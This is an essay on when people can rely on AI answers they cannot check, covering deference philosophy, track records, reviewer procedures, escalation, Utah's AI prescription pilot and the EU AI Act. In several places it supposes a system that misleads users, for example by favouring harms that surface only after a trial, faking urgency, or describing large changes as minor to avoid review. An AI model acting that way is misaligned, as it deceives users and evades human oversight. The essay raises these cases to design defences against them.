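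The company that runs an AI system has its own interests, although the system itself has no salary or career to protect. A user can find out whether the company sells dehumidifiers, but will have much more trouble finding out whether training rewarded the system for pleasing people. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is especially hard for novices to notice, because the field's experts confirm one another's mistakes. AI systems from different companies could have the same problem if they were trained in similar ways.

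### Track record

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice who can't check an expert's statement when it is made may be able to check it later. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still see whether an expert has fixed it. Luck is an unlikely explanation for repeated success when each question has thousands of possible answers. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others.

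Building a track record is easier with AI in one respect, because testers can put thousands of old questions to the same model, provided it did not see the answers in training. But the developer may replace the model next month, and the new one may make different mistakes. Laypeople can never check some answers, such as advice on whether to leave a job. Experiments by Jones and colleagues also showed that a good record can make people easier to mislead.

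Following an answer one cannot check is most reasonable when the system has often been right about similar questions whose answers later became clear, and when nobody who controls it would gain from misleading the user. The user can then estimate from that record roughly how likely the new answer is to be right, and decide whether that is likely enough to act on. A user with little to lose can act on much weaker evidence.

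### Should an authority's answer replace one's own reasons?

A user who has found a reliable system may still have their own reasons to doubt a particular answer. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that such reasons should no longer count. As Christoph Jäger describes her view in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), someone who learns that an authority believes something should believe it too, and the fact that the authority believes it should replace all their earlier reasons for or against it. Philosophers call this preemption. Zagzebski compares it to stopping at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry.

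The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a user answers 70% of some yes-or-no questions correctly, a system answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the system is right on 27 of those. A user who always follows the system gets 90 right, while one who sticks to their own view in a random half of the disagreements gets 80.

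Lackey (2018) objects in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that preemption leaves people with no defence against absurd or harmful advice. If a churchgoer regards their pastor as a moral authority, and the pastor says women are morally inferior to men, then under preemption, the churchgoer should believe it and set aside all the evidence against it.

Zagzebski replies that outrageous advice can show that someone is not an authority. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient should trust their belief that the dose is too high more than their belief that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey answers that the patient can recognise the advice as outrageous only by comparing it with what they already know about pills, which is the weighing that preemption rules out. Members of a cult may also never notice anything wrong, because the group has shaped the beliefs they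 would use to judge its leader.

Lackey would treat experts as advisers whose word is strong evidence but never the only evidence. This allows policies that do better than Raz's, such as following the authority except when one is certain it is wrong. If the user in the example is certain the system is wrong in four of the 34 disagreements, and is right in three of those four, they get 92 questions right instead of 90.

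But that policy works only if people's certainty is a good guide to whether they are right. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, very confident participants were wrong 45% of the time. When such people overrode a system that is right 90% of the time, again assuming independent errors, they would be right only about 12% of the time.

Lackey's objection is most convincing for advice that is plainly absurd, like the 4,000 pills. If a doctor prescribes four pills a day when two would be right, most patients know nothing that would reveal the mistake, so weighing their own evidence doesn't protect them either. Lackey also suggests choosing advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen. That is risky when choosing an AI system, because developers can train these qualities into a system that is often wrong.

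### Can an AI system be an authority?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems could be authorities, but that the objections to preemption are even stronger for them. Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered their own reasons. It also shows none of the hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. Lange would have users defer by default, but hold back if any of these conditions applies:

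- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A person or another system of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The overflowing gutter is a reason of the last kind. The family can mention it and ask again, or weigh it against the answer themselves. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for default deference, though some medical imaging systems come close.

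In practice this is close to a moderate form of preemption. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a version in which people may rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. Lange's conditions amount to a list of such cases. They should catch many honest mistakes, but a system that misled people only occasionally, on questions where nobody else could give a reliable answer, might never trigger any of them.

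Other philosophers deny that AI systems can be authorities at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that such systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) objects that language models produce "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as talk produced without concern for the truth. Mizrahi also argues that nobody can hold them accountable for what they say.

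Mizrahi was responding to Rico Hauswald, who thinks philosophers should widen their idea of an authority to include language models. On his account, a user defers to a model by treating its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to justify believing them. Hauswald replied in the journal of the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is a good one, because people reasonably believe what a thermometer shows even though it has no concern for the truth either.

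In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) also defend the comparison with human experts. They argue that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that the categories of instrument and expert may overlap.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's outputs can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong for beliefs, since an accurate forecast is evidence whether or not anyone vouches for it. But responsibility can change whether acting is worthwhile. The family needed to be 75% sure before turning the contractor down, because a mistake would cost three times what a right decision saved. If the company that runs the system agreed to pay two-thirds of the cost of any mistake, they would need to be only 50% sure. The company would also have a reason to make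 its answers more accurate.

### Forecasting what the user would decide

A user who defers to the system on every question of fact still has to decide what they want. In Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, Christiano proposes asking the system which decision the user would judge best after thinking about the situation for a very long time, and having it go with the most likely answer. He designed this for an AI system that acts, but a person could ask a similar question and decide whether to follow the answer.

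He assumes that nobody can name a set of questions on which they would expect a human to do better than the system. Every decision is a choice between 0 and 1, and longer plans are series of such choices. The designers have to define three things:

1. **The user.** They give examples of how the user responds to different inputs, and specify how to learn a model of the user from them.
2. **The deliberation.** They describe a simple environment in which this imagined user can think for as long as necessary. The user might grow smarter, develop new sciences or simulate a whole civilisation.
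3. **The verdict.** The imagined user eventually outputs 0 or 1.

Nobody carries out the deliberation. The system only estimates how it would end.

For this design, Christiano proves that if a rival system would get better results by the imagined user's own standards, the rival must be more accurate on some of these questions. An answer is right if it matches the user's choice. To simplify the proof, he assumes that the imagined user scores every outcome from 0 to 1 and chooses partly at random, so that the probabilities of choosing two options differ by as much as the scores of their outcomes. If one option leads to a score of 0.65 and the other to 0.60, the user chooses them with probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%.

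Suppose a house renovation involves three decisions, and the rival takes them over one at a time from the start.

| Decisions the rival makes | Expected score of the result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | |
| The first | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| The first two | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| All three | 0.72 | +0.09 |

Each row differs from the one above only in who makes one decision, so the change in score equals the rival's chance of being right about that decision minus the original system's. The changes add up to 0.12, the rival's total advantage, because each score in between is added once and subtracted once (a telescoping sum). If the total is positive, the average change is too, so the rival is more likely than the original system to be right about a randomly chosen decision. Here the difference is four percentage points.

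The theorem means that nobody can get better results without a better question-answering system, provided that the deliberation captures what the user values. But a tiny advantage in accuracy can produce a large advantage in results. If the renovation took 1,000 decisions, the same advantage of 0.12 would require the rival to be right only 0.012 percentage points more often on average, a difference too small for any practical test of accuracy to detect.

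Christiano's own main objection is that nobody can ever run the deliberation. The designers therefore can't test whether they have defined it sensibly, or use its results to train the system on the questions it will face. They have to hope that what the system learned from other questions carries over. The imagined user would also have experiences nothing like ordinary life and might come to think differently from the real user, for example by becoming convinced that they are in a simulation and behaving erratically. Christiano thought that if the design failed, it would probably fail harmlessly, and that it was more likely to succeed than to fail harmfully.

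The proposal helps when a system would otherwise answer the wrong question, because it asks directly what the user would want. But it doesn't settle whether to follow the answer. If a system tells the family that they would turn the contractor down after a thousand years of thought, they can't check that answer either, and a system that misleads people could mislead them about this too. They also lack Goldman's best kind of evidence, because people can check an eclipse prediction when the day comes, but the family will never do the thousand years of thinking needed to check this answer.

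The family could test the system on shorter forecasts by having it write down what they will decide after a week's reflection, then opening the forecast when the week is over. If it were right about many such decisions, they would have some reason to trust its other one-week forecasts. Its forecast for a thousand years would still depend on how much they would change in that time.

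## What should people do when the checks are inconclusive or time is short?

A family that can neither check an answer nor find a good reason to defer to it still has to do something about the damp wall. Their case may be unclear for any of four reasons:

- **The evidence is close to the threshold.** They think there is a 73% chance that the cause is condensation, and they need to be 75% sure before turning the contractor down.
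- **The question is ambiguous.** They asked whether they could skip the treatment, which could mean this winter or for good.
- **They disagree about values.** One parent cares most about the cost, and the other won't accept any risk of mould near the baby.
- **They have too little time.** The contractor's quote expires tonight.

When checks are inconclusive, new evidence helps most if there was too little to go on, and a better question helps most if the original was unclear. Neither will settle a disagreement about values. When time is short, people depend mostly on what they decided earlier.

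### A small step when the evidence is close

Near the threshold for acting, acting and declining are worth about the same on average. If the water company is 98% sure of a proposal, just under its threshold, acting loses $200 on average, so its engineers would gain little by debating whether the right figure is 97.9% or 98.1%. But new evidence is most valuable near the threshold. The company should therefore either gather more evidence or choose quickly, preferring the option that is easier to undo.

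A small, reversible step is one way to get evidence. Suppose the company is only 95% sure. In thousands of dollars, the gain G is 10 and the loss L is 500, so acting fully is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5.

Instead, the company could try the change for a week in one tank that supplies nobody. The trial costs 1. If the proposal is harmful, the trial reveals this at a loss of 5, because the company has to clean the tank. The company adopts the proposal only if the trial finds no harm, which is worth

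0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 − 1 = 8.25.

A proposal with an expected loss of $15,500 has become one with an expected gain of $8,250.

Few trials reveal every harm. Let s be the chance that the trial reveals the harm in a harmful proposal. If it doesn't, the company goes ahead and loses the full 500. The plan is then worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × [5s + 500(1 − s)] − 1 = 24.75s − 16.5,

which is better than declining only if s is above two-thirds. If s is 90%, the plan is worth about 5.8. If s is 50%, it loses about 4.1, and the company would do better to decline without a trial.

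A one-week trial in one tank would probably reveal that a new chemical clouds the water, but not that it corrodes pipes over ten years. A system that gains from misleading people could favour proposals whose harm appears only at full scale or after the trial ends. The company should therefore design the trial without letting the system suggest how long it lasts or what to measure. Some steps also look small but can't be undone, such as publishing a customer's address.

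After the trial, the company can ask a new question that includes the measurements. It can repeat this after each further step, going only as far as the latest results justify.

### A second reviewer

When a trial is impossible, another person may be able to provide evidence. Usually, one person sees the system's answer and accepts or rejects it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this with a procedure in which a person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

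Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The procedure then gives the right answer with probability

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 82.6%.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it.

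Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing sets of decisions, including diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They simulated it by combining answers people had given without AI. The procedure beat the usual arrangement in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. It required a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases.

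The gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers. When the AI was right and disagreed with the first person, tie-breakers agreed with it 71% of the time, while people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who received its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. People and AI systems evidently find some of the same cases hard, so their errors are not independent.

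The procedure therefore reduces false refusals but adds false acceptances. This trade-off was worthwhile in these data because the AI was right 77% of the time and the comparison counted both errors equally. For the water company, a false acceptance is 50 times as bad as a false refusal, so it should reject the answer when its reviewers disagree instead of looking for a tie-breaker.

Reviewers never read the AI system's arguments under this procedure, so the system can't persuade them of anything. But they must be able to answer the question without its help. On one set of hotel reviews, people working alone correctly distinguished fake reviews from real ones only 51% of the time, and the procedure sometimes did worse than giving them the AI's answer with an explanation. A very capable system is most useful on questions like these, which people can't reliably answer alone.

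### Recording one's own answer first

A user who has no second reviewer can still write down their own answer before looking at the system's, which makes a disagreement hard to overlook. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a measure that interrupts quick judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such measures to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, pause before confirming a diagnosis or have to name an alternative.

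Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion in an early experiment. They analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the other three, they saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

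When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the slower designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. People who had no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. But overall accuracy with the two kinds of design was almost the same, at 56% for the ordinary ones and 57% for the slower ones. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% with the ordinary designs and 67% with the slower ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

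In 100 such questions, the slower designs would prevent four false acceptances and cause about four extra mistakes when the AI was right. That is not worthwhile if the two kinds of error are equally harmful, but it would be well worthwhile for the water company. The three slower designs did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than a short wait. People also rated the slower designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that relied on user ratings might well choose a design that protects less well against the AI's errors.

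*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that other evidence on answering first is mixed, although a large 2019 study by Green and Chen found that it improved decisions.

### Asking a narrower question

People often notice that a question was ambiguous only after they get an answer that doesn't quite fit. Language models make this more likely. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs as Oracles* that models rarely ask for clarification and tend to fill in missing details and commit to an answer.

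The user can ask the system to list the possible meanings of the question and answer each one. If all the answers lead to the same action, the ambiguity doesn't matter. If the family can safely skip the treatment this winter but perhaps not for good, they need to ask what would show, by spring, whether the wall was drying out. This narrower question has fewer possible meanings, and its answer suggests a check.

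Splitting a question into narrower ones gives people more answers to judge, and those answers together may still leave out something important. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a method that splits a complex task into steps and lets people decide at each step whether to rely on the AI. Its success depended on how accurately people made those intermediate decisions. Narrower questions therefore help only if people can judge the answers better than they could judge the answer to the original question.

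### Defaults for when time runs out

A default is what people will do if they have not decided by a certain time. The conference organiser used one by rejecting the schedule when the rounds ran out. People should choose a default before they read the answer, because they rarely suspend judgement once they have seen it. In the last experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants who lost money for wrong answers suspended judgement on 39% of the questions when they worked without AI, but on only 7% when its advice appeared automatically.

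Refusing is a good default when a refusal costs little and people can ask again later. It is a bad one when delay also does harm. Suppose the water company's sensors give a strange reading at night, and the system advises warning residents to boil their water. A needless warning would cost $50,000, while failing to warn them of real contamination would cost $2 million. The threshold for acting is then

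50,000 / (2,000,000 + 50,000),

or about 2.4%. The company should send the warning even if it thinks the system is probably wrong, and waiting until morning for a laboratory result would be a serious mistake. For the same reason, doctors who suspect bacterial meningitis often start antibiotics before a test confirms it.

A system that misleads people can also exploit this low threshold by claiming that an action is urgent, as telephone fraudsters do, so that the user demands less evidence. The company can guard against this by requiring evidence of an emergency from outside the system, such as the sensor reading. It can also agree beforehand on a short list of emergency actions that do little damage if the alarm is false. The list could include a warning to boil water, but it should not include permission to switch off the treatment plant's safety controls.

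### Escalation by stakes

Few organisations can afford to have every answer reviewed. Escalation means sending an answer to a more careful or more senior reviewer when it meets some condition, such as a large possible loss. Even a perfect review is worth no more than the smaller of G, the gain from acting on a correct answer, and L, the loss from acting on a wrong one. If either is below the reviewer's fee, the user should decide alone.

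People should sort questions by the action they might take in response, not by how the system describes that action. Otherwise a system could avoid review by presenting a large change as a minor adjustment. People should also consider related actions together, since ten small changes to a treatment plant may add up to a change large enough to need review.

People can also escalate the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right on each case, and used the estimate to adjust what people saw. The adjustment reduced over-trust without making people distrust good advice.

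How much such estimates help depends on their quality. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which an AI is right on 80% of cases. People who have practised working independently get 84.9% of cases right if they always do so. If they instead work independently only when a warning appears, a perfect warning raises their accuracy to about 90%, but a warning that appears on 60% of the AI's errors and 40% of its right answers lowers it to 83.9%.

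The example also shows a drawback of escalating rarely. People who have only ever followed the AI get 78.0% right when they work alone, because they have had no practice on the cases it gets wrong. These figures come from a model, not from observations of real reviewers, but they suggest that reviewers should keep handling some cases without help.

### When the disagreement is about values

The water company was willing to adopt a proposal that was 98% likely to be safe, while a parent living nearby wanted 99.5%. More evidence can sometimes end such a dispute without changing anyone's values. If the company starts out 95% sure that the proposal is safe, and a trial that reveals 95% of harmful proposals finds nothing wrong, the probability that it is safe rises to 99.7%, which is above both thresholds. If the parent's threshold is 100%, no trial will help, and the two sides have to agree on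 who decides.

Personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner, may have no answer that is right for everyone. Cheng and colleagues studied how people ask AI such questions. They use "oracle" more narrowly than alignment researchers do, to mean an AI that people treat as an all-knowing authority on these questions. They distinguish requests for the AI to make a judgement from requests that help users make it themselves. For example, someone might ask "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" or might ask what would make such criticism fair or unfair.

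The researchers used a language model to classify about 68,000 prompts from two public collections and 140,834 messages donated by 52 people. In the public collections, more than 90% of the requests to interpret a situation or judge someone's conduct left the judgement to the question-answering system, as did about 45% of the requests about what to do. For the same donor, the odds that a personal question did so rose by about 40% a year. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most common kind of request, and after seeing the analysis, 19 said they intended to hand over fewer judgements.

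In a separate experiment, 520 people discussed a real decision with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human. Both partners were language models. People left the judgement to their partner in 20.0% of their messages to the "AI" and 11.1% of those to the "human". The models had different instructions in the two groups, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

Models can be trained to leave more of the judgement to the user, but people don't necessarily like the result. Cheng and colleagues showed people pairs of responses, and people preferred the less directive one 46% of the time. When asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose it 53% of the time, which could be chance. The study didn't track what people went on to decide, so it doesn't show that asking for considerations leads to better choices than asking for a verdict.

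A verdict can still be useful to someone who does not intend to follow it. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin toss reflected what they already wanted. A user can likewise notice whether the system's verdict brings relief or disappointment. Unlike a coin toss, however, a language model's verdict tends to match any preference the question reveals.

People can also ask for the best case against the choice they are leaning toward. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For someone who put family first and was considering a promotion, one adviser would recommend turning it down to spend time with the children. The second would recommend the same, but to stay free for a better offer. The third would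 recommend taking it because the money would help support the family.

When asked which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision, participants chose the third kind 40% of the time, the first kind 31% and the second 29%. The third kind appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear alternatives based on what they care about. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the third adviser, for example because they thought the promotion was better for the family.

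Given new tasks, such as responding to a conflict or screening job candidates, participants rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when choosing one to consult and 38% of the time when choosing one to act for them. People seem more willing to hear a system's view on a question of values than to let it settle the question.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots in the state, covering prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

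Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

In the first stage, the system only advises a physician, who decides whether to act. From the second stage on, the system itself acts, and the review can only limit the damage. This combines escalation by stakes with a series of small steps. Creams and gels are a sensible place to start because irritation usually goes away when the patient stops using them, though the right treatment could be delayed if the rash is not acne.

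If a physician checked 100 prescriptions and found no errors, the error rate for similar patients would be below about 3% with 95% confidence. With 500 prescriptions and no errors, it would be below about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error, and a physician who sees the system's choice first may notice fewer than one who chooses a treatment independently. The weekly sample is meant to catch changes. If the error rate had risen to 5%, a sample of 20 prescriptions would have a 64% chance of including at least one error.

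### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a more general rule for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the law describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output.

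For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules days before they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

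### Do such rules improve decisions?

Awareness of automation bias is probably not enough to prevent it. Jones and colleagues warned participants that their adviser might be wrong, and most still followed its wrong answers. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects two causes of over-reliance, the design of systems and the setting in which people use them. An overseer who knows about automation bias but has only 30 seconds per case may not have time to counteract it.

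The experiments by Berger and colleagues give some support to the two-person rule, but not to every version of it. Their reviewers answered without seeing the AI's answer. Two officers who each look at a match the system has already proposed could both be biased towards confirming it, even if they never speak to each other. The rule would have better support if the officers first had to pick the person out of several similar photographs without knowing which one the system had chosen.

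A direct test would randomly assign cases to different rules and count both wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, weighted by the harm they do. Measuring only accuracy would have hidden the main effect in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, and a rule that rejects every answer would score perfectly if researchers counted only false acceptances. Such tests need many cases when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a rule halved the rate of wrong prescriptions from 3% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 1,500 patients under each rule, whereas Utah's pilot moves to weekly samples after 500.
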